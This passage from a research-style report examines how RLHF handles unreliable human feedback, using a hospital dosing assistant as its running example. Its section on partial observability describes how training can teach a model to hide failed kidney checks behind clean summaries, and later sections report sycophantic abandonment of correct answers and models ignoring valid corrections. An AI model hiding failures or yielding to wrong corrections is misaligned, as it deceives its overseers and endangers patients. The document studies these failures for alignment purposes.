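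The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, and the critique doesn't change that. It does undermine the broader claim that a normal, well-run RLHF pipeline will produce a model that misleads people this much. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some support for that claim from a different setup. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received an evaluator's top rating, an increase of 48%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading selections of true facts became more frequent on one of its benchmarks. However, this result measures how often the model used misleading language and doesn't show whether people were misled by it.

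### Feedback from someone who sees only part of the case

Hiding the passage resembles the conditions for feedback on the hospital's assistant, though it may have been a poor imitation of a well-run pipeline. An annotator often doesn't have the kidney results, and a patient may thank the assistant before anyone knows whether the treatment worked. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what a model learns through RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what it did.

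In their account, a person judges an answer by the value she expects it to have, given what she sees:

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \mathbb{E}_{B}\big[\,G \mid \text{what she sees}\,\big].$$

$G$ is the true value, and $B$ stands for the evaluator's beliefs about what she can't see. Standard RLHF then trains the model to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

Suppose the assistant has to check a patient's kidney results before it proposes a dose, and the check sometimes fails. The pharmacist sees only the assistant's summary. If the summary doesn't mention a failure, she believes with probability $p$ that the assistant completed the check. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

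| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the check and writes a short summary | 10 | $10p$ |
| Completes the check and documents every step at length | 8 | 8 |
| Fails to complete the check and reports this | 2 | 2 |
| Fails to complete the check and writes the same short summary | 0 | $10p$ |

If she is trusting ($p = 0.9$), a hidden failure scores 9 and an honest report only 2, so training teaches the assistant to hide failures. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If she is suspicious ($p = 0.1$), reporting a failure scores higher than hiding it, but a short summary of a completed check scores only 1. The assistant therefore learns to document every step, which wastes her time and lowers the true value from 10 to 8, a problem they call overjustification. For any $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the assistant learns both to hide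 failures and to document every step of completed checks.

Their theorem covers more than this example. It assumes that each situation always looks the same to the person, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that, given her beliefs, the person makes only the random errors in the Bradley-Terry model. Lang and colleagues consider the last assumption optimistic. If no policy both is the best and looks best to her, the policy RLHF learns must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The argument extends to DPO. Because the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, collecting more labels from the same limited view would not solve the problem.

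Lang and colleagues tested two small examples in which an agent installs software and a simulated human sees only the log. When they gave the algorithm a description of what the human could see and believed, it learned the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had not. In the fourth, two outcomes with different true values looked identical to the human, so the algorithm could not learn from her choices which one she would have preferred.

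A developer would rarely know a real pharmacist's beliefs well enough to use this correction. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on the full facts. In the hospital, a pharmacist could judge most answers from the summary and check the full patient record for a random sample. Cases where the record changes her judgement would reveal failures that the assistant had learned to hide.

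## Weighting feedback by how reliable its source is

A majority vote gives the hospital's best pharmacist the same influence as a colleague who does little better than guessing. If the hospital knew how often each of them was right, it could weight their answers accordingly. It usually doesn't know, so most research on weighting is about how to estimate reliability or train a model without a separate estimate for each person.

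### How much each opinion should count

Suppose the right interval for a patient is either eight or twelve hours, and nothing yet favours one over the other. A pharmacist who is right with probability $p$ says twelve. By Bayes' rule, her answer multiplies the odds in favour of twelve by $p/(1-p)$. If several people answer and their errors are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

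$$\log\frac{P(\text{twelve})}{P(\text{eight})} = \sum_{\text{said twelve}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{said eight}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of $\log 9$, or 2.20. At 70% the weight is 0.85, and at 60% it is 0.41. If the first person says twelve and the other two say eight, the total in favor of twelve is $2.20 - 0.85 - 0.41 = 0.94$. The odds are then 2.57 to 1, so twelve has a probability of about 72%.

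A majority vote would have chosen eight hours. Over many cases, a majority vote among these three people would be right 83% of the time, less often than the expert alone. The weighted rule always follows the expert because her weight exceeds the other two combined, but her colleagues' answers still affect how confident we should be in hers. When all three agree, the probability that she is right rises to 97%.

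Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 20% of the time has a negative weight, so their answer counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

The rule depends on accurate reliability figures. If the expert is actually right less than 78% of the time, her two colleagues' answer should be chosen over hers. The rule also depends on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose two colleagues who are each right 80% of the time both say eight. Together they outweigh the expert by 16 to 9. But if they learned from the same chart and always make the same mistakes, their two answers should count as one, and the odds favour the expert by 9 to 4.

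### Estimating reliability without known answers

The hospital could test each pharmacist on cases with known answers, but it would need other experts to establish those answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method that needs only the answers people gave. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from the recorded ones. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips, describes it in four steps:

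1. Estimate the correct answer to each question from everyone's answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate how often each person matches these estimates.
3. Estimate the correct answers again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose pharmacists A, B and C each judge whether the same 100 prescriptions are safe. The table groups these invented prescriptions by which pharmacist disagreed with the other two.

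| Who disagreed | Prescriptions | Chance that the majority is right, first estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39 | 98% | 97% |
| A alone | 15 | 67% | 28% |
| B alone | 19 | 78% | 85% |
| C alone | 27 | 90% | 93% |

A agrees with the majority vote on 85 prescriptions, B on 81 and C on 73. Under weights based on these figures, the majority has only a 67% chance of being right when A disagrees with it, so in the next round A gets a third of the credit for each of those 15 cases. By the sixth round, A's answer is more likely to be right than the majority's. The estimates eventually settle at 90% for A, 70% for B and 60% for C, the same figures as in the earlier example.

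The method can identify A as the best judge from how often each pair of judges agrees. A agrees with B on 66 prescriptions and with C on 58, but B and C agree on only 54, barely more than chance. If B and C were the accurate judges, they would agree more often.

The table shows exactly the average counts that three such pharmacists would produce, but real samples vary. If the four counts were 38, 14, 20 and 28 instead, the final estimate would be that A is never wrong. A hospital would therefore need many more than 100 cases. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), it would also need at least three people who do better than guessing, and the repeated steps may still stop short of the best estimate.

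Dawid and Skene's full model gives each person a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each possible answer for each correct answer. For example, if 80% of prescriptions are safe, a pharmacist who approves everything is right 80% of the time, but her approval carries no information. Her confusion matrix would show that she approves every unsafe prescription as well as every safe one.

The method fails when people share errors. Suppose B and C are each right 70% of the time but always give the same answer because they learned from the same chart. A, whose errors are independent, is right 90% of the time. On average, A disagrees with them on 34 of 100 prescriptions and is right on 27 of those. The majority vote always matches B and C, so the method starts by rating them as perfect and A as 66% accurate. Repeating the steps doesn't change this. The hospital ends up with answers that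 are 70% accurate, though A's alone would be 90% accurate. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, calls independence the model's key assumption. Checking a few of the disputed prescriptions against known answers would reveal the problem.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the method to preference labels for language models. It reduces each annotator's confusion matrix to a single reliability score and discards comparisons that the method estimates to be ties. The paper claims that the score does not penalise annotators who judged many ambiguous comparisons. This is doubtful, because in Dawid and Skene's model a person's chance of error depends only on the correct answer, not on the question's difficulty. An extension called GLAD accounts for difficulty by setting the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(\alpha\beta)$,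 where $\alpha$ is the person's ability and $\beta$ is higher for easier questions (*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, 2026).

A developer can also estimate workers' reliability while training the reward model, as Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026) do from comparisons in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. They use the Boltzmann model of choice, in which a worker's reliability is a number $\beta$ that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. For two answers with a gap of 1, a careful worker with $\beta = 2$ picks the better one 88% of the time, and a careless one with $\beta = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. Once training has estimated each worker's $\beta$, a careless worker's labels affect the rewards less.

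### Correcting for a known noise rate

Developers often have only one label for each pair of answers, with no record of who gave it. They may still be able to estimate the noise rate $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label is reversed. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses this rate to correct the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference labels.

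Let $\ell_+$ be the DPO loss for the correct label and $\ell_-$ the loss for its reverse. The developer sees a label without knowing which of the two it is, but can calculate the loss both for the label as recorded and for its reverse. The aim is to find weights $a$ and $b$ for these two losses that give $\ell_+$ on average. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the recorded label is correct and the weighted loss is $a\ell_+ + b\ell_-$. With probability $\varepsilon$ it is wrong and the weighted loss is $a\ell_- + b\ell_+$. The average is

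$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\big]\,\ell_+ + \big[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon)b\big]\,\ell_-.$$

For this to equal $\ell_+$, the first bracket must be 1 and the second must be 0. Solving the two equations gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as recorded}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

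At a noise rate of 0.2, the weights are $0.8/0.6 = 1.33$ and $-0.2/0.6 = -0.33$. For the earlier pair of answers, the ordinary DPO loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the reverse. The robust loss is $-0.02$ with the correct label and 1.65 with the wrong one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the robust loss averages $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 = 0.31$, the same as with clean labels. The ordinary loss would average 0.51.

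The weights grow quickly as the noise rate approaches 0.5, where a label is no better than a coin toss and the formula divides by zero. The last column shows how many times more labels robust DPO needs than ordinary DPO would need with clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues put this ratio at roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ for a simplified kind of policy.

| Noise rate | Weight on the recorded label | Weight on its reverse | Labels needed |
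|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.13 | −0.13 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 100 times |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 2,500 times |

With weights this large, a few more wrong labels than usual in one batch can push the policy in the wrong direction. The correction is right only on average, and near 0.5 the average needs a very large number of labels to converge.

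Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on a small model that completed film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the correct labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them at random. After 1,000 training steps, reviews from the model trained with robust DPO scored 0.99 out of 1 for positive sentiment, as high as those from a model trained with DPO on clean labels. Reviews from the model trained with DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88.

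They also used real human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. The noise rate in these labels is unknown, so they tried four values and found that 0.1 worked best. With a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO. This smaller gain over DPO is probably a better guide to ordinary use, since 40% random flips are an extreme case that fits the method's assumptions exactly.

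Trying several values is a reasonable way to set the noise rate if errors are random, because random errors in the test labels lower every version's score without favouring the wrong one. But if the pharmacist mislabelled the test cases in the same way as the training cases, the version that best reproduces her mistake will score highest.

### Three other ways to treat doubtful labels

Label smoothing is an older and more cautious correction. It uses the same two losses but adds them, with weights of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Its application to DPO is called conservative DPO. Suppose careful pharmacists would prefer the twelve-hour answer 90% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are flipped, so only 74% of the recorded labels favour it. Robust DPO aims to recover the 90%, while ordinary DPO learns 74%. Label smoothing learns only 64%, because it pulls the estimate further towards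 50% instead of undoing the noise. In Chowdhury and colleagues' film review test, label smoothing scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers. Their method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to the score gap for each label:

$$P(\text{label } i) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \delta_i\big).$$

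A positive correction explains a surprising label without changing the rewards. Since enough corrections could explain any set of labels, the training loss includes a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for each one, which keeps most of them at exactly zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a label gets a correction only if the reward model gives it a probability below 40%. A corrected label still influences training, but the correction limits how much.

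Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the right rewards if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the total number of labels. A pharmacist who misreads every tenth case would break this condition, because her errors grow in proportion to her labels. R3M may still help her hospital, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Xu and colleagues' method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), gives each example its own flip probability. Xu and colleagues estimate this from the length of the two answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their rewards are. The loss is

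$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded label and $\varepsilon_x$ is the estimated flip probability for that example. Training alternates between improving the policy and improving the estimates of $\varepsilon_x$. An example with an estimate of 0.5 has no effect on the policy, and above 0.5 training follows the reverse of the label.

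The next table compares how strongly one label moves the policy under each method. The first column of figures is for a label that the policy gives a 10% probability, and the second is for a label that it gives 90%. The noise rate is 0.2 for methods that use one, and $\lambda$ is 0.6 for R3M.

| Method | Label the policy finds unlikely | Label the policy finds likely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.10 |
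| Label smoothing | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Robust DPO | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| R3M | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| FA-DPO | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Robust DPO responds more strongly to every label and relies on the correct ones to outweigh the wrong ones. FA-DPO gives little weight to labels that are unlikely under the policy. This protects the policy from wrong clicks, but it also weakens the effect of the pharmacist's correction when the policy is confidently wrong. KTO has the same problem.

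### How the methods performed

Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M on three simulated robot tasks with artificial errors added to the feedback. Some errors imitated judges who get close calls wrong or pay too much attention to the end of a sequence, and others reversed the clearest comparisons. R3M beat standard training in all but one setting, although the results of individual runs overlapped.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on human labels with no added noise. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, R3M's answers in dialogue beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. A simpler method, which trained once, removed doubtful labels and trained again, did about as well on summaries but used twice as much computation. R3M applied a correction to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude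 3's judgments matched these labels less often than the rest, which suggests but doesn't prove that many of them were mistakes.

Xu and colleagues created their noise with a formula that used the same kinds of features as FA-DPO, such as answer length. This favoured their method, though they let it use only length to detect the flips. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model correctly ranked pairs of answers in clean test data from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback.

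| Labels flipped | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 54% | 48% | 71% |

With 40% of the preference labels flipped, robust DPO did worse than both ordinary DPO and random guessing. In Chowdhury and colleagues' test, it had matched training on clean labels with the same share flipped. The main difference is probably that their flips were random, while these followed a pattern that a policy can learn as if it were a real preference. Without added flips, FA-DPO ranked answers better than DPO, but judges did not prefer the answers it generated to DPO's.

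These results support correcting for noise when a developer has evidence about its pattern. None of the tests measured how the methods handle mistakes by domain experts. A hospital could test this by having a senior panel review a sample of its pharmacists' labels and checking whether a method gives less weight to the labels the panel judged wrong.

### Judges who are reliable only on some questions

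A pharmacist who works with adults may judge 90% of adult prescriptions correctly but only 55% of prescriptions for premature babies. Using her average accuracy for both would give her feedback too little weight on adult prescriptions and too much on those for premature babies.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, study how a system can learn from teachers with different specialities. They use the Boltzmann model but let each teacher's $\beta$ vary with the question. The algorithm is not given these values, so it has to learn whose feedback to trust on which questions.

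Their experiment shows that choosing the right teacher can greatly improve results, but not how to identify that teacher. Four simulated teachers with different specialities gave feedback on two simulated control tasks. When the algorithm chose a teacher at random for each question, its final reward averaged 396 on the first task and 259 on the second. When it chose the most expert teacher, the averages were 756 and 890. Results on the first task varied widely across its five runs, but the improvement on the second was clearer. The researchers told the algorithm which teacher was the most expert, and acknowledge that this would not be possible with people.

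Some comparisons fall outside everyone's expertise. A heart specialist and a kidney specialist can each rank two answers within their own field, but both may be unable to say whether an answer about the heart is better than one about the kidneys. Daniels-Koch and Freedman reduced the number of such comparisons by choosing similar pairs. On one task this lowered the reward, possibly because the algorithm learned little from very similar pairs. Selecting for both similarity and disagreement among several reward models worked better.

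*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) proposes dividing cases into regions and learning how much to rely on each expert in each region. The hospital might have one set of weights for adults and another for newborns. But finer divisions leave fewer cases for each estimate. If a pharmacist is right 90% of the time, the standard error of an estimate of that rate is 3 percentage points with 100 checked cases and more than 9 with 10.

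Research on expertise can suggest an initial weight for an expert's feedback before there are enough cases to measure its reliability. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) cites Kahneman and Klein's finding that expert intuition is valid where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A hospital pharmacist who sees the next day's blood tests gets that feedback, so a developer should be more cautious about the initial weight for a pharmacist who never learns what happened to the patient, however long she has worked.

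### Choosing whom to ask

If some people give more reliable feedback than others, a developer can use that difference when deciding whom to ask, as well as when weighting the answers. Active teacher selection means choosing which person to ask each question, whereas active learning means choosing the questions. An early version, *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), assumes the developer already knows each teacher's error rate.

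*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and Wray, 2023) adds differences in teachers' cost and expertise. Its framework, the Hidden Utility Bandit, models the trade-off between learning more about what people want and acting on what the system has already learned. The paper's algorithms choose when and whom to ask, and they did better than the baselines. The applications were proofs of concept, so they don't show how much an organization such as a hospital would save.

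The log-odds rule gives a simple version of this choice. In the opening example, the expert's answer had a 72% probability after two colleagues disagreed. Another colleague who is right 60% of the time could not change the decision, because twelve hours would still be the more probable answer whatever he said. Someone who is right 80% of the time could change it. In general, one more independent opinion can reverse a decision only if the reliability of the person giving it exceeds the current probability of the leading answer.

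Matching one expert who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote of nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. Asking the nine is cheaper only if each charges less than a ninth of the expert's fee.

A less reliable judge can provide more information than an expert about how much better one answer is than another. In the Boltzmann model, a very reliable expert picks the better answer almost every time, whether the difference is large or very large. A less reliable judge makes more mistakes when the difference is smaller, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the difference. For a score gap of 3, one comparison by a judge with $\beta = 1$ provides about 40 times as much information about the gap as one by an expert with $\beta = 3$. This holds only if people's mistakes follow the model's formula. The hospital should still ask the expert if it only needs to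 know which dose is safe.

### When the dissenter is right

The main objection to weighting is that it can discount a correct minority. Suppose ten pharmacists review the same 100 prescriptions, 20 of which are unsafe because of a newly discovered drug interaction. Only three of the pharmacists know about the interaction. They reject those 20 prescriptions, the other seven approve them, and all ten agree on the rest. Dawid and Skene's method would rate the seven as perfect and the three as 80% accurate, so the three would lose influence for correctly rejecting the unsafe prescriptions.

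Methods that weight individual labels carry the same risk. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for every comparison. These separate estimates could fit any set of labels, so the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable and correct the minority that does not fit. If most comparisons are mistaken, the method will change the labels that were right.

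The problem can grow over time if a system updates people's weights according to whether they agree with the consensus. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes such a system for sorting products into categories for price statistics. Annotators who agree with the weighted vote gain influence over later votes. In the paper's simulation, the software breaks ties at random and treats the result as the consensus, so an annotator can lose influence by chance. The design for actual use instead leaves the weights unchanged after a tie.

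A group with different values can also disappear. Recall the pharmacists of whom 60% preferred dosing every eight hours and 40% every twelve, each for a good reason. A developer who mistakes the 40% for noise might set robust DPO's noise rate to 0.4. The method would then estimate the share of people who truly prefer eight hours as

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4}{1 - 2 \times 0.4} = 1.$$

It would train the policy as if everyone preferred eight hours. Ordinary DPO would at least have preserved the 60–40 split in its estimate.

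One reply is that weighting can also protect a minority. Pharmacist A in the first table outweighed B and C together, which could never happen in a majority vote. But A had shown her reliability by agreeing with each of them on other cases, and B and C did not share their errors, whereas the seven pharmacists who had not heard of the drug interaction all made the same error.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting annotators by their own consistency, for example whether they give the same answer when asked again later, in different words or with the options in another order. Someone who consistently disagrees with everyone else would keep her full weight. The paper also suggests separating variation caused by inconsistent answers from variation caused by consistent differences between annotators, which may reflect real preferences. For questions of value, weighting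 by consistency is better than weighting by agreement. For questions of fact it is not enough, because a pharmacist who learned the wrong dosing rule will also be consistent, so the hospital also needs cases with known answers or patients' later results.

Neither approach resolves cases where people consistently want different things. Bukharin and colleagues mention earlier work that trains a mixture of reward models for people with different preferences. In the dosing example, the assistant could instead ask whether the patient would take a night-time dose, because the disagreement is about what suits each patient.

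The most practical safeguard is to check labels with low weights before discarding them. Suppose the hospital had 10,000 expert judgements and a method flagged 10.8% of them, as R3M did with the summaries. Reviewing these 1,080 labels at 15 minutes each would take 270 hours and cost about $30,000 at the $111 rate used earlier, roughly a tenth of what the judgements originally cost. The reviewers should include someone who did not learn from the same chart as the majority.

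## When a model should follow a correction and when it should question it

Weighting methods such as Dawid and Skene's apply to stored labels. When a pharmacist contradicts the hospital's assistant during a conversation, the assistant itself has to weigh her correction against its own answer.

### How far a correction should move a confident model

Suppose the right interval is either eight or twelve hours. The assistant proposes eight and gives that answer a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A pharmacist who is right 90% of the time says twelve. By the log-odds rule, her answer divides the odds by 9 if her errors are independent of the assistant's:

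$$\frac{19}{9} \approx 2.1, \qquad P(\text{eight}) = \frac{2.1}{1 + 2.1} \approx 68\%.$$

The assistant should keep its answer but be much less sure of it.

Now suppose the assistant is overconfident, and only 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. The odds should have started at 7 to 3, and her correction lowers the probability that its answer is right to about 21%. The assistant should switch to twelve hours. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such patients.

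| Assistant's true accuracy | Disagreements | Assistant right | Pharmacist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 70% | 340 | 70 | 270 |

If its confidence is justified, an assistant that stands by its answers gets 50 more cases right than one that always accepts corrections, but if it is overconfident, it gets 200 fewer right. So weighing corrections helps only if the assistant is well calibrated, which the hospital can check only against a record of past answers.

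Current models can be badly calibrated on hard questions. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested Google's Gemini 4.0 Argon on Humanity's Last Exam. The model answered 45.6% of questions correctly. Its Brier error, the average squared difference between its stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.438. Stating 46% confidence for every answer would have given about 0.25. Errors in the exam's answer key may account for part of the gap.

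The pharmacist's 90% can also be misleading, because she doesn't object at random. The effect of an objection should depend on how much more often she objects to wrong answers than to right ones. If she objects to 60% of the assistant's wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by 30, and the assistant's confidence should fall from 95% to 39%. She may also have seen kidney results that the assistant has not. Once she mentions them, the assistant should work out the dose again, because its original 95% was for a patient whose kidney function was unknown.

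### Why inferring can beat obeying

A simpler policy is to do whatever the pharmacist says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyzes what is lost by always obeying. In its model, a person gives a robot (the paper's word for any autonomous system) an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to carry it out. Both want the same result, but only the person knows what it is. The value of an action $a$ is $\theta \cdot \phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the action's features, such as its effect on the infection and on the kidneys, and $\theta$ is how much each feature matters to the person. The person orders action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(a)/\beta}$, as in the Boltzmann model used earlier, except that a larger $\beta$ here means more mistakes.

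The argument for inferring what the person wants has four steps:

1. An obedient robot does exactly as well as the person's orders, including the mistaken ones.
2. Every order is evidence about $\theta$, so a robot that combines many orders can learn what the person wants even though some of them are wrong.
3. If the robot takes the action that is best under its average estimate of $\theta$, its expected reward is never lower than an obedient robot's. The two are equal only if the person never makes a mistake.
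4. The robot can gain this extra reward only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns more, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are right.

All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. Suppose the pharmacist has set the dosing interval for 50 patients with weak kidneys, choosing twelve hours for 45 of them and eight hours for 5. If the five were slips, an assistant that infers her aim and always proposes twelve hours will be right every time, while an obedient one will repeat her 10% error rate. But suppose she chose eight hours for those five because their infections were life-threatening, and the assistant's model of her preferences has no feature for severity. It will still treat the five as slips and give the sickest patients too little of the drug, whereas an obedient assistant would have been right all 50 times.

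In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features could likewise do worse than obedient robots. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones, and obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model. Mistakes about the person's error rate did less harm. A robot that estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood, a simple method, takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes.

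This method also tests for missing features. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether its estimate from that order alone would have led it to the same action. If its model is adequate, the two actions will nearly always match, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing features and that the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models of people are better.

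### Assistance games

The general form of this idea is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that depends on a goal $\theta$ known only to the person. The assistant tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^{\text{person}}_t, a^{\text{assistant}}_t; \theta)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The person's approval is only evidence about $\theta$, so misleading the person earns the assistant nothing. In theory this removes the incentive to hide failures that Lang and colleagues found in RLHF.

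Solving these games is hard because the assistant has to plan without knowing the goal. Earlier work had used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft, a block-building video game, with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Their own algorithm trained a neural network to predict the intended house and the person's next actions, then used these predictions to plan. With a simulated partner, this assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 200 to 158.

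It also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When the assistant built a wall too high and a player removed one block, it inferred the intended height and removed the other excess blocks.

The training software had a copy of the intended house and could calculate the reward exactly, which no hospital can do for a prescription. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues only outline an approach in which one model plays the user and another judges whether the task is complete. An assistant trained this way would learn the judge's mistakes about dosing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to language-model agents that can ask the user questions, with a penalty for each action. Its method requires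 a fixed model of how users behave, so it carries the risk that Milli and colleagues identified. Assistance problems still can't be solved exactly in general, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the person's first action can reveal the goal.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which goal a person has but assumes that the person has a single consistent goal. Pharmacists who value a cure, convenience and low drug resistance may have no fixed way to weigh these goals against each other.

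### Giving way too easily and failing to learn

Language models accept some wrong corrections and reject some right ones. Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested for both failures in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. After a model gave the right answer, a simulated user suggested a wrong one without any evidence. Averaged over four sets of questions, two small Llama models abandoned their right answers 71% and 74% of the time, Gemma 50% and Qwen3 17%. When a model was wrong and the user gave it a reference note with supporting evidence, the models corrected themselves only 54–64% of the time. They did so less often when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

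Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences, as the findings described earlier suggest it does. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting findings on whether models are already sycophantic before that training, and attributes part of the disagreement to differences in how studies measure sycophancy.

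Giving way isn't always harmful, because some of the abandoned answers are wrong. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines both effects in one formula. If a model is right with probability $a$, abandons right answers at rate $k$ and corrects wrong ones at rate $c$, a challenge changes its accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

which is positive only if $a < c/(c+k)$. Lee told small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer. Qwen3-4B was right on 66% of the questions in one test. With room for a reply of about 1,000 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. With only 96 tokens, it had too little room to reason and corrected 12.3%, and its accuracy did not improve.

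At the longer reply's rates, challenging every answer raises a model's accuracy if it starts below 76% and lowers it if it starts above. A hospital assistant that was right 95% of the time would lose about 11 points. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because such an assistant would probably abandon right answers less often, as Qwen3-4B did on an easier test, and because pharmacists object mainly to answers they think are wrong. Still, a habit of reconsidering that helps a weak model can harm a strong one, which has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

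Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, studied the opposite failure in models including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4. After each wrong answer, another model with access to the correct answer explained the mistake without revealing the solution. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds but levelled off below what the feedback should have made possible. On problems from a mathematics competition, even the best models fell 15–25% short of that level. Depending on the task, 63–100% of the two Claude models' remaining errors came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback.

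Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained these failures. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong, which looks like real resistance. On the mathematics problems, a model may have accepted the explanation but been unable to finish the solution. Forbidding earlier answers helped but did not close the gap. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on naturally occurring data, where feedback raised the share of problems that a large model fixed from 70% to 89%.

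### Why fixing one failure can worsen the other

A model that rarely accepts corrections from users may be ignoring everyone. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compares how often recent models adopted an answer suggested by the user and by a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed them 78% and 98% of the time. On half of the questions, the model had first been wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5's 27% adoption rate means that it rejected many valid corrections, even though it looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5.

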